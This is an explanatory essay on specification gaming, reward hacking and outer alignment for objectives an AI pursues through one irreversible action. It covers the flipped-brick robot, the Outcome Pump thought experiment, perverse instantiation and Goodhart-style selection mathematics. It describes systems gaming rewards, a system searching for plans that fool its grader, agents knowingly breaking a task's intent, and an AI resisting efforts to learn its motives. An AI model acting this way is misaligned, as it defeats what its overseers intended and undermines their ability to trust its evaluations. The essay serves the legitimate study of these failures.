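# Specification gaming and outer alignment when an AI system gets one irreversible attempt at an objective

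## What a one-shot objective is and how it can go wrong

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what the person who wrote it wanted. In most machine learning, developers can fix this, if tediously, by looking at what went wrong, correcting the objective and running the system again. They can't do this with a one-shot objective, because the system pursues it through a single irreversible action.

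The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He considered machines whose action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. Anyone who starts such a machine, he wrote, had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on an enormous stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

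Nothing in the factory breaks down. The owner could have stopped the line on any day of those six months but had no reason to, and the power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who learns too late that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this position to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send no signals about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand up.

### Objectives, proxies and optimisers

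An objective is the goal as a person gives it to a system, in words, in code or as a score. The intended goal is what the person wanted, including everything too obvious to state. The factory owner, for example, wanted bottles that somebody would buy. A proxy is a measurable substitute for the intended goal, such as bottles per day for profit.

Machine learning depends heavily on proxies. Rudner and Toner explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) that its algorithms typically require a designer to write down a mathematical function for the system to maximise or minimise, and that this function is only a simplified version of what the designer wants. Minimising errors on a set of labelled pictures, for example, works well as a proxy for classifying any picture correctly, but good proxies are harder to find for more complex tasks.

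An optimiser is a system that searches many possible actions or outputs for one that scores highly on an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses the word more narrowly, for systems that search internally against an objective they explicitly represent. A bottle cap keeps water in reliably, but it isn't an optimiser in this sense because its designer did the searching.

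Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for a high-scoring action. In the simplest arrangement, called best-of-n, a system generates n candidate actions and uses the one with the highest score, so a larger n means more pressure. The candidates come from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action that a person or system might take without optimisation.

In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that when an objective is slightly wrong, a poor algorithm can end up closer to the intended outcome than a very good one. This can happen because only the very good algorithm finds the intricate solution that exploits the error. Writing the objective correctly therefore matters more as algorithms improve.

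### The block-stacking robot

The standard illustration comes from an earlier DeepMind project. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, with 7.5 seconds for each attempt. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more of a numerical reward. The arm learned nothing when only a finished stack earned a reward, because random movement almost never produces one, so the researchers added smaller rewards for steps along the way. In one version, a finished stack earned 1 and a brick at least 3 cm above the table earned 0.25. They assumed the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

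During the design work, however, they had at one point calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm learned to collect this reward by flipping the red brick over, which puts the bottom face on top and is much easier than placing the brick on the blue one.

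Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions look obvious after seeing the flip but are easy to leave out beforehand. A person stacking the bricks by hand wouldn't need to be told either one.

The mistake did very little harm because it happened in simulation, where the researchers could see it, change the reward and train again. Their final controllers completed the stack from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

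### Three gaps between a wish and its result

The brick experiment contains more than one kind of error, and fixing one kind leaves the others in place.

A written objective can differ from what its writer meant. Popov and colleagues rewarded a robot arm for reaching for and grasping a brick, and it gripped the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. The arm had grasped the brick, as the reward required, but the researchers wanted a grasp that would let it stack the brick, and the reward left out that condition.

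What the system measures can also differ from what the person wrote. "Lift the brick" is a reasonable instruction for one step of the task, but the program measured the height of one face, and flipping the brick raised that face while the brick stayed on the table. Rereading the instruction would not have exposed the fault, which lay in how the program turned the instruction into a number.

Finally, the predicted result of an action can differ from the actual one. A system that chooses an action in advance relies on a forecast of its effects, and a wrong forecast can ruin the outcome even if the wording and the measurement are perfect. For a controller trained in simulation and then installed on a physical arm, the simulator provides the forecast. Popov and colleagues found a generally good match between simulation and the physical arm in their first experiments, but conceded that it is hard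 to judge how simulated results carry over. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, separates the problem of prediction from the problem of writing down what people want. It uses a world model to describe how the system affects the outside world and a safety specification to describe which effects are acceptable.

Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification. The "ideal specification" is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, the "design specification" is the proxy that the designer builds in, and the "revealed specification" is what the system is observed to do in the real world. The observed behaviour may reveal errors in the design, which is helpful if there will be another run. With a one-shot objective, the behaviour appears only once the action is under way or finished, which is too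 late to correct the design for that attempt.

### Names for the failure

Reward hacking, as used here, is specification gaming that exploits a reward or score used in training or testing. The flipped brick is an example of both. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for exploits during training, while others apply it to the exploitation of any evaluation, even after training has ended. The paper counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function.

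The constraints on a system can be flawed, as well as its scoring rule. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning researchers, separates cases where a system games a flawed training signal from cases where it breaks limits that its designers assumed but never enforced. Someone who checks only the scoring rule can miss the second kind.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mathematical account. It defines the proxy gap as Δ(x, y) = T(x, y) − P(x, y), where T(x, y) is the true value of output y in situation x and P(x, y) is its proxy score. If P is always lower than T by the same amount, the gap does no harm, because both rank the options in the same order. The paper calls a reward misspecified when P does not preserve T's ranking. For a system that takes only its top-scoring action, only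 the top of the ranking matters, and a proxy that ranks ordinary actions well may still be wrong there.

They use "reward hacking" only for optimisation that raises the proxy score while lowering the true value. This is stricter than the definition of specification gaming, which requires only that the intended goal goes unmet. The flipped brick would be a marginal case under the stricter definition, because the stack was not built but nothing was damaged.

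Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues explain how this happens in language-model training. Early on, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that barely featured in the data behind the score, and for these outputs a high score no longer indicates quality.

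An odd solution can be a good one. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which broke the game's conventions so badly that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped brick on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions and say there is no objective way to tell the good kind from the bad. The rest of the game showed that Move 37 was good, but a person who has to approve a strange, high-scoring plan before an irreversible action must decide without seeing how it turns out.

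### Outer and inner alignment

Outer alignment is the match between the objective given to a system and the intended goal. The flip was an outer alignment failure, because the arm became very good at exactly what the reward measured. Inner alignment is the match between the objective a system was trained on and the goal it pursues. Hubinger and colleagues introduced both terms for systems that training has turned into optimisers.

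A correct objective does not guarantee that a trained system pursues it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. The reward is correct, but an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn identical scores throughout training. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. This kind of failure can also occur together with a wrong objective, and the Alignment Forum entry *Outer Alignment*, by markovial, Pace and Dakara, warns that even experienced researchers often cannot tell which of the two they are looking at.

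### Degrees of one-shot and irreversible

An outcome is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost in the time available. Because it depends on cost and time, irreversibility is a matter of degree. Wiener's unsold bottles could be melted down, but that would not save an owner who is already bankrupt, and a firm with larger reserves might have survived the same six months.

Whether an objective is one-shot is also a matter of degree. The factory performs the same operation thousands of times, but the owner gets only one attempt at the objective because no useful information comes back between the first bottle and the last. If the owner had heard about the unsold stock every week, there would have been about twenty-five chances to correct the same production run.

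Almost any action counts as one-shot if the term is read loosely. *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, an essay mainly about the risk of AI systems seizing power, observes that any action resting on an assumption is a "critical try" if a critical failure would follow should the assumption be false. Sipping from a bottle of water is a critical try because it assumes the water contains no deadly poison, and a drinker who is wrong cannot learn from the mistake. This doesn't worry people because the assumption is almost certainly true. The lack of a second attempt is worrying only when there is also a real chance that the objective, the measurement or the prediction is wrong.

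Long training does not remove the problem. Popov and colleagues' arm learned the full task in under 10 million simulated steps, or about 67,000 attempts at 150 steps each, all at the training objective. If its owner then tells it to set down a fragile, irreplaceable part, it gets only one attempt, and its record with Duplo bricks is evidence of how it will do only so far as the two jobs are alike. The same is true when a user gives a language model an untested goal. As Rudner and Toner say, testing catches the crude errors, and people deciding whether to use a system should be concerned about errors that stay hidden until it has run for a long time or at large scale.

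### Why the evidence is indirect

Researchers normally measure how often something fails by repeating it, but they cannot repeat an attempt whose outcome is irreversible. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt. People therefore learn about one-shot objectives from substitutes, including proofs, laboratory tasks that researchers can reset, accidents small enough to recover from, and thought experiments such as the Outcome Pump, an imaginary wish-granting machine.

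*On first critical tries in AI alignment* gives the moon landing as an example of a complex technical feat that people got right the first time, by working in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough to learn from. The essay treats whether this approach can work for AI as a separate question from whether there is only one attempt. One reason it might not work is that a capable system might actively resist efforts to learn its motives while the stakes are low.

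Wiener described the same difficulty in machines that would learn to conduct a push-button war. They could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before they had enough experience. They would have to learn from war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. Wiener wrote that if those rules differ from what a country actually wants for itself, the machine may well produce a policy that wins on points but sacrifices every interest the country has at heart, including its survival.

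## Thought experiments about literal wishes

Stories about wishes that come true ruinously are far older than computers. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener retold one, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", as a warning about automation. A couple wish on a talisman for £200. Soon a man from their son's employer arrives to say that their son has died in a factory accident and that the company is offering them £200. Wiener thought such magic was dangerous because it takes wishes literally, granting what people ask for rather than what they intended or should have asked for. He expected automation, particularly machines that learn, to be literal-minded in the same way.

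Wiener thought this problem most serious when, as in his bottle factory example, nobody can tell until the end how far a wish has succeeded. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car regulated by photoelectric sensors unless it had a handle that let him take over when he saw the car heading for a tree.

The monkey's paw is a weak model of a machine because its harm is intended. In the story, a holy man enchanted it to teach people the folly of defying fate, and engineers don't build machines for that purpose. Later thought experiments describe wishes that are granted literally but without malice.

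### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device with no mind, called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and then tosses a coin, the coin lands heads, because the pump resets any run that ends in tails.

The user can also express degrees of preference by giving each outcome its own reset probability. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1% of the time, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the chance that the user ends up with outcome o is proportional to P(o) × (1 − r(o)), where P(o) is the probability of o in an ordinary run and r(o) is its reset probability.

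In the story, a fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The pump doesn't accept English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of her, selects her whole body, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the building's centre. A moment later the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

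This result scores very well on the measure the user entered. The scanners identified the right woman and measured the distance correctly. The fault is in the objective, which doesn't require her to be alive when she gets out.

Yudkowsky then supposes that the user had ruled out explosions by giving a reset probability of almost 1 to any outcome that scatters the building's materials over too large a volume. This time the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A longer wish might also rule out the walls crumbling until nothing separates inside from outside, and a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire. Someone has to think of each disaster before the wish can exclude it. The user would recognise any of these disasters on picturing it, but writing down all such judgements beforehand would take an enormous table with an entry for every possible course of events.

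The wish omits more than her survival. The user would rather she came out unburned, and would rather a firefighter escorted her out than a monster seized her. The user would accept the family dog's death to save her, but not a neighbour's. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. A person's morality has a finite Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that reproduces all of that person's judgements), but that program can still be extremely long.

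The pump can run the same evening millions of times if it needs to, but the user writes the reset rule once and cannot revise it between runs. The user therefore gets only one attempt at specifying the objective.

### Why the Emergency Regret Button fails

The pump has a safety device, the Emergency Regret Button, that appears to solve this problem. Every wish automatically includes a reset probability of nearly 1 for any future in which someone presses the button. In the story, the user has barely begun to reach for it when a burning beam falls out of the sky and kills them.

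The button works by removing futures that contain a press. The remaining futures include those in which the user is content and those in which the user is dead, unconscious or too far away to press it. Suppose 99 out of 100 explosions would leave the user able to press the button. The device makes explosions about a hundred times rarer relative to a clean rescue, which is a real benefit, but nearly every explosion that still happens is one in which the user could not press it.

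"Nobody pressed the button" is therefore a proxy for "nobody regrets the result", and it has the same weakness as distance from the building. Pressing the button rewinds time and gives the person a true second attempt, but this doesn't make the wish safe, because it helps only if the person is able to press the button.

### Perverse instantiation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on it, explains it as an AI doing what people ask, when the request turns out to be best satisfied in unforeseen and destructive ways. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. If its programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they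 ask for happiness instead of smiles, it puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

Programmers can miss such plans because they never picture them. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies attributes this to natural biases and filters, which lead people who hear "make people smile" to imagine an AI telling jokes. Yudkowsky gives a real example. Some early biologists argued that if evolution favoured groups that stayed small, it would produce voluntary restraint in breeding. When researchers selected for small groups in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. Cannibalism keeps a group small, and cannibals out-reproduce individuals who restrain their breeding, but the biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves.

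Bostrom classifies perverse instantiation as a "malignant" failure, one that involves human extinction. *Superintelligence 12* states that such a failure allows no second try, and that it presupposes a great deal of success because only an extremely competent system could cause it.

The number of chances a person gets depends partly on the kind of system. In his book, Bostrom distinguishes three kinds. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly long-range objectives in the world. A genie, such as the Outcome Pump, is the clearest case of acting once, because it commits to one plan per command, and a further command helps only if the first result is repairable. An oracle only gives answers, and a person can question an answer before doing anything irreversible, although a person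 who can't judge it may end up relying on it completely. A sovereign acts continually, but people may set its objective only once, as the owner did with Wiener's bottle factory.

Bostrom also considers a genie that previews the likely result of a command and asks for confirmation. A preview would have saved the mother if it had shown the explosion, so the difficulty becomes ensuring that the preview shows what matters.

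### The shared argument

The pump, the paw and the smiling faces rest on the same three premises.

1. Many different plans satisfy the objective as written.
2. The optimiser ranks these plans by the objective, and what a person would consider or accept plays no part in the ranking.
3. The objective leaves out values that make some of these plans terrible.

A system can therefore fully satisfy its objective and still produce a terrible result. If the system gets only one attempt, nobody can use that result to correct the objective.

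One coherent story is enough to establish this, because the conclusion is only about what can happen. The story also shows how the problem is structured, and so how a designer could address it, by shrinking the set of available plans, changing how the system ranks them, or supplying the missing values. A chess program that plays only for checkmate ignores nearly everything people care about, but it does no harm because its plans consist only of legal chess moves.

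A story can't establish how often a literal optimiser would choose a destructive plan. Yudkowsky had the gas main explode, but he could have had the same wish bring a fire engine. The claim that a literal optimiser *will* choose a destructive plan also requires the premise that such plans tend to score higher or be easier to reach than acceptable ones. There is some reason to believe this of the mother's wish, because an acceptable rescue would take her only as far as the pavement, while a nuclear weapon, as Yudkowsky notes, would carry her further still. Whether the premise holds elsewhere depends on the objective and the system.

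### How likely each outcome was beforehand

A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the pump's rules make the explosion improbable. Firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and hurl people out. Since the pump multiplies these starting probabilities, it should usually produce a rescue.

Some invented numbers show how the objection works. Suppose an ordinary run has a 1 in 10 chance of a rescue and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an explosion that throws the mother clear, making a rescue 100,000 times more likely. If the most disfavoured outcome has a 99% reset probability and the most favoured has none, the wish can shift the odds between them by a factor of 100 at most. Even if the wish favoured the explosion this strongly, a rescue would still be 1,000 times more likely.

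The reader contrasted two ways of entering the wish. The first resets time with probability 0.999999 unless the mother is more than 100 metres away within five seconds. No rescuer can move her that fast, so nearly everything that meets the condition is violent. The second resets time with probability 0.999 unless she is more than 100 metres away within twenty minutes, which an ordinary rescue can achieve. The reader concluded that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe.

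Yudkowsky's story doesn't give the reset probabilities for the wish about the mother, so nobody can calculate its result. His separate example of a money machine has only a weak preference for larger sums. It gives $10 a reset probability of 99.999999% and $100 one of 99.99999%, so $100 is ten times as likely to avoid a reset. If $10 was a thousand times more common than $100 before any resets, the user would still get it a hundred times as often. But a rule that kept raising the preference steeply with every extra metre would at some point outweigh the rarity of explosions.

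Other readers replied that the relevant probabilities are set by physics and may be very different from a person's expectations. If each run restarts from almost the same physical state, the runs differ only through tiny random events. Such events might be more likely to set off a gas explosion, or to corrupt the pump's sensors so that it registers a rescue that never happened, than to make a fire engine arrive five minutes earlier. The first reader accepted that a person's own expectations were the wrong distribution to use, but thought the argument survived unless the fire was almost certain to kill the mother anyway. The disagreement depended on how much quantum randomness can change in a few minutes, which none of them knew. One participant added that if the pump draws its outcomes from a bizarre distribution, the machine is more at fault than the wish.

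The objection refutes the claim that no wish to the pump is safe, at least as a general rule. It leaves the weaker claim intact and makes it more precise, because the danger now depends on the base distribution and the strength of the preference applied to it. A best-of-n system that compares ten plans of the kind people usually propose will probably return an ordinary plan, but one that compares ten million is much more likely to find an extraordinary one. Quantilisers apply this observation by choosing at random among the better plans in a base distribution instead of always taking the top one.

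### Machines that understand the wish

The pump takes a photograph and a distance as input, whereas people can now instruct a language model in ordinary words. Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argues that this should make people more optimistic about specification. The post mainly addresses Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

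Barnett distinguishes three achievements. A system *understands* human values if it can work out what people would approve of. People have *specified* those values if they can consult a function that reliably evaluates any outcome. A system *cares* about the values if it acts to promote them. Understanding doesn't guarantee specification, because a system that understands the values might lie or stay silent when asked about them.

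Barnett's claim concerns specification. He argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, told good outcomes from bad almost as reliably as an average person, and generally did what users meant, not just what they literally said. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answer as an adequate "human value function". His test case was the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Soares had called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at a task like that.

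Bensinger answered this line of thought earlier, in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013). Barnett reads the essay as a warning about a system that sticks too closely to the function its programmers wrote with an imperfect understanding of human values. Even if the system later understands those values perfectly, it keeps maximising the flawed function, because the function contains no instruction to do otherwise. Adding "become friendly once you understand friendliness" doesn't help, since the programmers would have to put that into code too.

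This answer assumes that programmers fix the objective before the machine understands people. Language models have reversed that order, since a developer can now consult a system that understands ordinary instructions before deciding what to build. Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected machines to master language only just before reaching general human ability, which would have been too late to help. He quotes Bensinger, who concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted such language skills so early.

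In a note added to the post in May 2024, Yudkowsky rejects the premise that his story was about understanding. He points out that its central example isn't an AI and says the story is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which affects how much a developer must get into a system's preferences but not what the system could predict. He had already said in a comment on Barnett's post that he never expected superintelligent machines to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. Barnett replied that he had never attributed that view to Yudkowsky.

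Another commenter there compared asking GPT-4 what is good with dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. A program that does this is also very short, but nobody would call it progress on alignment. Other commenters listed some ways the comparison is unfair. A stranger lacks the context and thinks too slowly for a machine to consult about every decision, while a language model built into the system could have the whole context and keep pace with it.

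Barnett has the stronger argument on the third premise. Someone who gives a language model the mother's wish doesn't have to list exploding gas mains and broken necks, because the model's knowledge of people can supply much of what the words leave out. The second premise still holds in any system that ranks plans by something other than that knowledge. Developers could use the model's own verdict as the score, as Barnett suggests, but the verdict then becomes a proxy, and an optimiser that searches hard enough may find plans that the model wrongly approves. Matching a person's judgement of ordinary outcomes is a low standard for this job, because the model has to judge plans nobody has thought of. One commenter accepted that current models do care about people's preferences and asked whether this would survive a large increase in optimisation pressure. Even at low pressure, understanding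 doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since experimenters have caught language-model agents knowingly breaking the intent of a task.

### Whether anyone needs an objective that is safe to maximise

Barnett and his critics both discuss objectives that a machine could safely maximise. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks such an objective is unnecessary and the wrong thing to aim for. He describes the standard plan in three steps: write an objective that captures the intended goal almost perfectly (outer alignment), train a system on it, and make the system care about nothing else (inner alignment). He thinks this division turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones.

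Turner uses a diamond-producing machine to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield, and developers build a system whose only goal is a high estimate from the grader. That system has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, whereas a system whose goal was to produce diamonds would not, because fooling the grader adds no diamonds. Turner is 95% confident that any grader for a complex real-world task can be fooled in ways unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. He advises developers to stop building systems that aim for high evaluations, instead of continuing to strengthen the grader.

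Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like one. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't ultimately want lifted paws, but the treat works because of the habits it builds. Similarly, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising the output of his brain's reward system, although past rewards helped to form his loyalty. Turner infers that the only known human-compatible values arose without inner alignment to a reward.

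Hubinger and colleagues treat a gap between the training objective and the system's actual goal as a failure, while Turner thinks developers should sometimes want one. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* comes close to Turner's position. It argues that the motivations that matter most for safety are those that lead an AI to reject options for rogue behaviour, and that these apply to actions more than to long-term outcomes. In the burning building example, a rescuer with a firm aversion to killing people would not need to rank every possible rescue correctly. If the aversion extended to ways of killing people that nobody had listed, it would also differ from the user's patches.

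Critics have challenged Turner on that proviso. One reader accepted his account of training but drew the opposite conclusion, that if rewards shape values only indirectly, developers have even less control over the result. Another pointed out that the grading must still be right in the situations that training reaches. If a system is rewarded for hiding a diamond from the evaluator, the reward shapes its values in the wrong way. Turner did not claim to have a complete alternative, and he calls predicting how rewards shape a system's values the bottleneck problem.

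Turner and Yudkowsky disagree less about the Outcome Pump itself than this suggests. Turner agrees that nobody knows how to write a real-world objective that a pure maximiser could pursue safely when people can't specify the plan themselves, and he takes this as a reason not to build pure maximisers. His objection therefore applies most strongly to a trained system that acts on its own learned values. It applies much less when a person has such a system propose a million plans and automatically carries out the one with the highest score. The system's learned values influence which plans it proposes, but the final choice depends only on the score.

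## Mathematical results on choosing by an imperfect score

A system that carries out only its top-scoring plan needs that plan's score to be accurate, but a plan is more likely to come top if its score is too high. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how much this matters under various assumptions. Searching harder always improves the result under some assumptions, but under others it doesn't help or makes the result worse.

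### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option can come top because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, so picking the highest estimate favours overestimated options as well as good ones.

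Suppose, for example, that three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks the option with that estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the average overestimate is about 2, according to a textbook passage by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject.

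The average disappointment, meaning the chosen option's score minus its true value, shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the best option is then more likely to score highest on its true value alone. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and at 0.21 when they are 2 apart. An error in their original simulation had produced 0.22 and 0.05.

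In a more realistic model, the candidates also vary in true value. A candidate's score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

A candidate with score u has an expected true value of u/2. V and X have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so their expected values given the score are equal, and those two values must add up to u. The result also holds for the winner of a search, because the system picks the winner by its score alone.

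The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of n scores averages √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. That expected maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Candidates compared | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner | Average true value if V itself were the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
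| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The score overstates the winner's value by a factor of two however many candidates are searched, and the gap between score and value grows from about 1.1 with 10 candidates to 2.3 with 1,000. A larger search still helps, because the winner of 1,000 is worth twice as much on average as the winner of 10. A candidate with a score of 4.58 has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worse than the average candidate.

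The overstatement does harm when acting on the score means giving up something of value. Suppose that carrying out a plan permanently uses up a site worth 3 units. The plan's score of 4.6 appears to justify this, but its expected value is only 2.3. Someone who could repeat the decision would notice the shortfall after a few rounds and start to discount the scores, but someone with a single attempt has to discount the score before acting.

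Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with a prior expectation of how valuable such options usually are. In the model above, the correction halves every score. This changes the forecast but not the ranking, so the same candidate still ranks first.

The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had an accurate label of 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels had large random errors and ranged from 36 to 60. Someone who took the labels at face value would choose the box marked 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50.

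The right discount depends on how much the values and errors vary. If V has variance a and X has variance b, the share of the score that is real value is a/(a + b). In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend this to errors correlated with the true value. If the covariance is c, the share is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which is 1/2 when the variances are equal and the covariance is zero. They state the result for cases where the true value varies more than the error.

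The numerator, a + c, is also the covariance between the score and the true value. So if everything is normally distributed, selecting by any score that correlates positively with the true value keeps producing better winners as the search intensifies. But the score gradually becomes useless for ranking the top candidates against each other, because among them its correlation with the true value falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law.

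Real cases can break these assumptions. The two variances may be unknown for a kind of action that no one has taken before, and another commenter on the online introduction found it far from obvious which prior to use. Developers can estimate both variances from a record of ordinary plans and their results. But the result of a search over a million candidates depends on the far end of the error distribution, and a few hundred ordinary plans provide almost no evidence about its shape there.

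### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution.

Now suppose that V is still standard normal, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x of at least 1. These errors are all positive, but adding the same amount to every candidate's score does not affect the ranking. The error has a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 1 for the normal error, and the score correlates slightly better with true value, at 0.76 instead of 0.71. Someone comparing the two scores on ordinary data would probably prefer this one.

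| Candidates compared | Winner's average true value, normal error | Winner's average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

The two scores work about equally well for choosing among ten candidates. Among a million, the candidate with the highest heavy-tailed score is barely better than one drawn at random, although its score is typically above 100.

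This happens because a very high score, such as 20, is almost always the result of a huge error. A true value above 10 has a probability of less than 1 in 10²³, while an error above 20 has a probability of 1 in 8,000.

Under the heavy-tailed distribution, a higher true value also does little to raise a candidate's chance of reaching that score. A candidate with a true value of 1 needs an error above 19, and one with a true value of 0 needs an error above 20. The first is only 1.17 times as likely as the second. At a score of 100 the ratio falls to 1.03, so as the score rises, the winners' true values become more like those of all the candidates. Under the normal distribution, an error above 19 is roughly 300 million times as likely as one above 20.

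Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a system that selects from all candidates scoring above a threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit. The expected true value returns to the unselected average if three conditions hold:

- The error is independent of the true value.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed.
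- The tail of the true value is lighter than the tail of the error by a sufficient margin.

By contrast, the expected true value grows without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error is independent and has a sufficiently light tail.

The "catastrophe" in the paper's title means only that the search does no better than picking an average candidate. An average candidate may be acceptable if the candidates are plans that experienced people would propose. The outcome is worse if most candidates are harmful and the search was supposed to find the rare safe one.

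The third condition is essential because the result depends on how the tails of V and X compare. If V and X had the same heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, the symmetry argument would still apply, and true value would make up half of the winning score on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when the true value has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the highest scores become an excellent guide to true value. Kwa and colleagues describe financial returns as heavy-tailed, and in a field like finance, a search for extreme scores may well find extreme successes.

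El-Mhamdi and Hoang also examine a true value that cannot exceed 1, so a very high score must come mostly from error. If the error has an exponential distribution, the expected true value rises at first and then levels off, after which further search is useless. If the error follows a power law (a distribution whose tail shrinks like a power of x, as 1/x³ does), the expected true value rises and then falls back to the unselected average. With power-law errors, a higher score among the top candidates tends to mean a lower true value. This is because worse candidates need larger errors to pass the threshold, and the larger the error needed, the further above the threshold the candidates that pass tend to score.

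They offer a rough guide to how selective a person can safely be. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures do not apply generally. In another of their examples, where the true value also follows a power law, the harmful effect appears only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

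### Errors that depend on the true value

Many of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case without this independence in which the expected true value of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. At every level of true value, the error averages zero and has the same variance. It differs only in the shape of its tail, which is heaviest for the worst candidates.

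Real plans may follow this pattern, because drastic plans can do the most harm and may also be the hardest to evaluate, since people have little experience with anything like them. The largest errors would then occur among the most dangerous plans.

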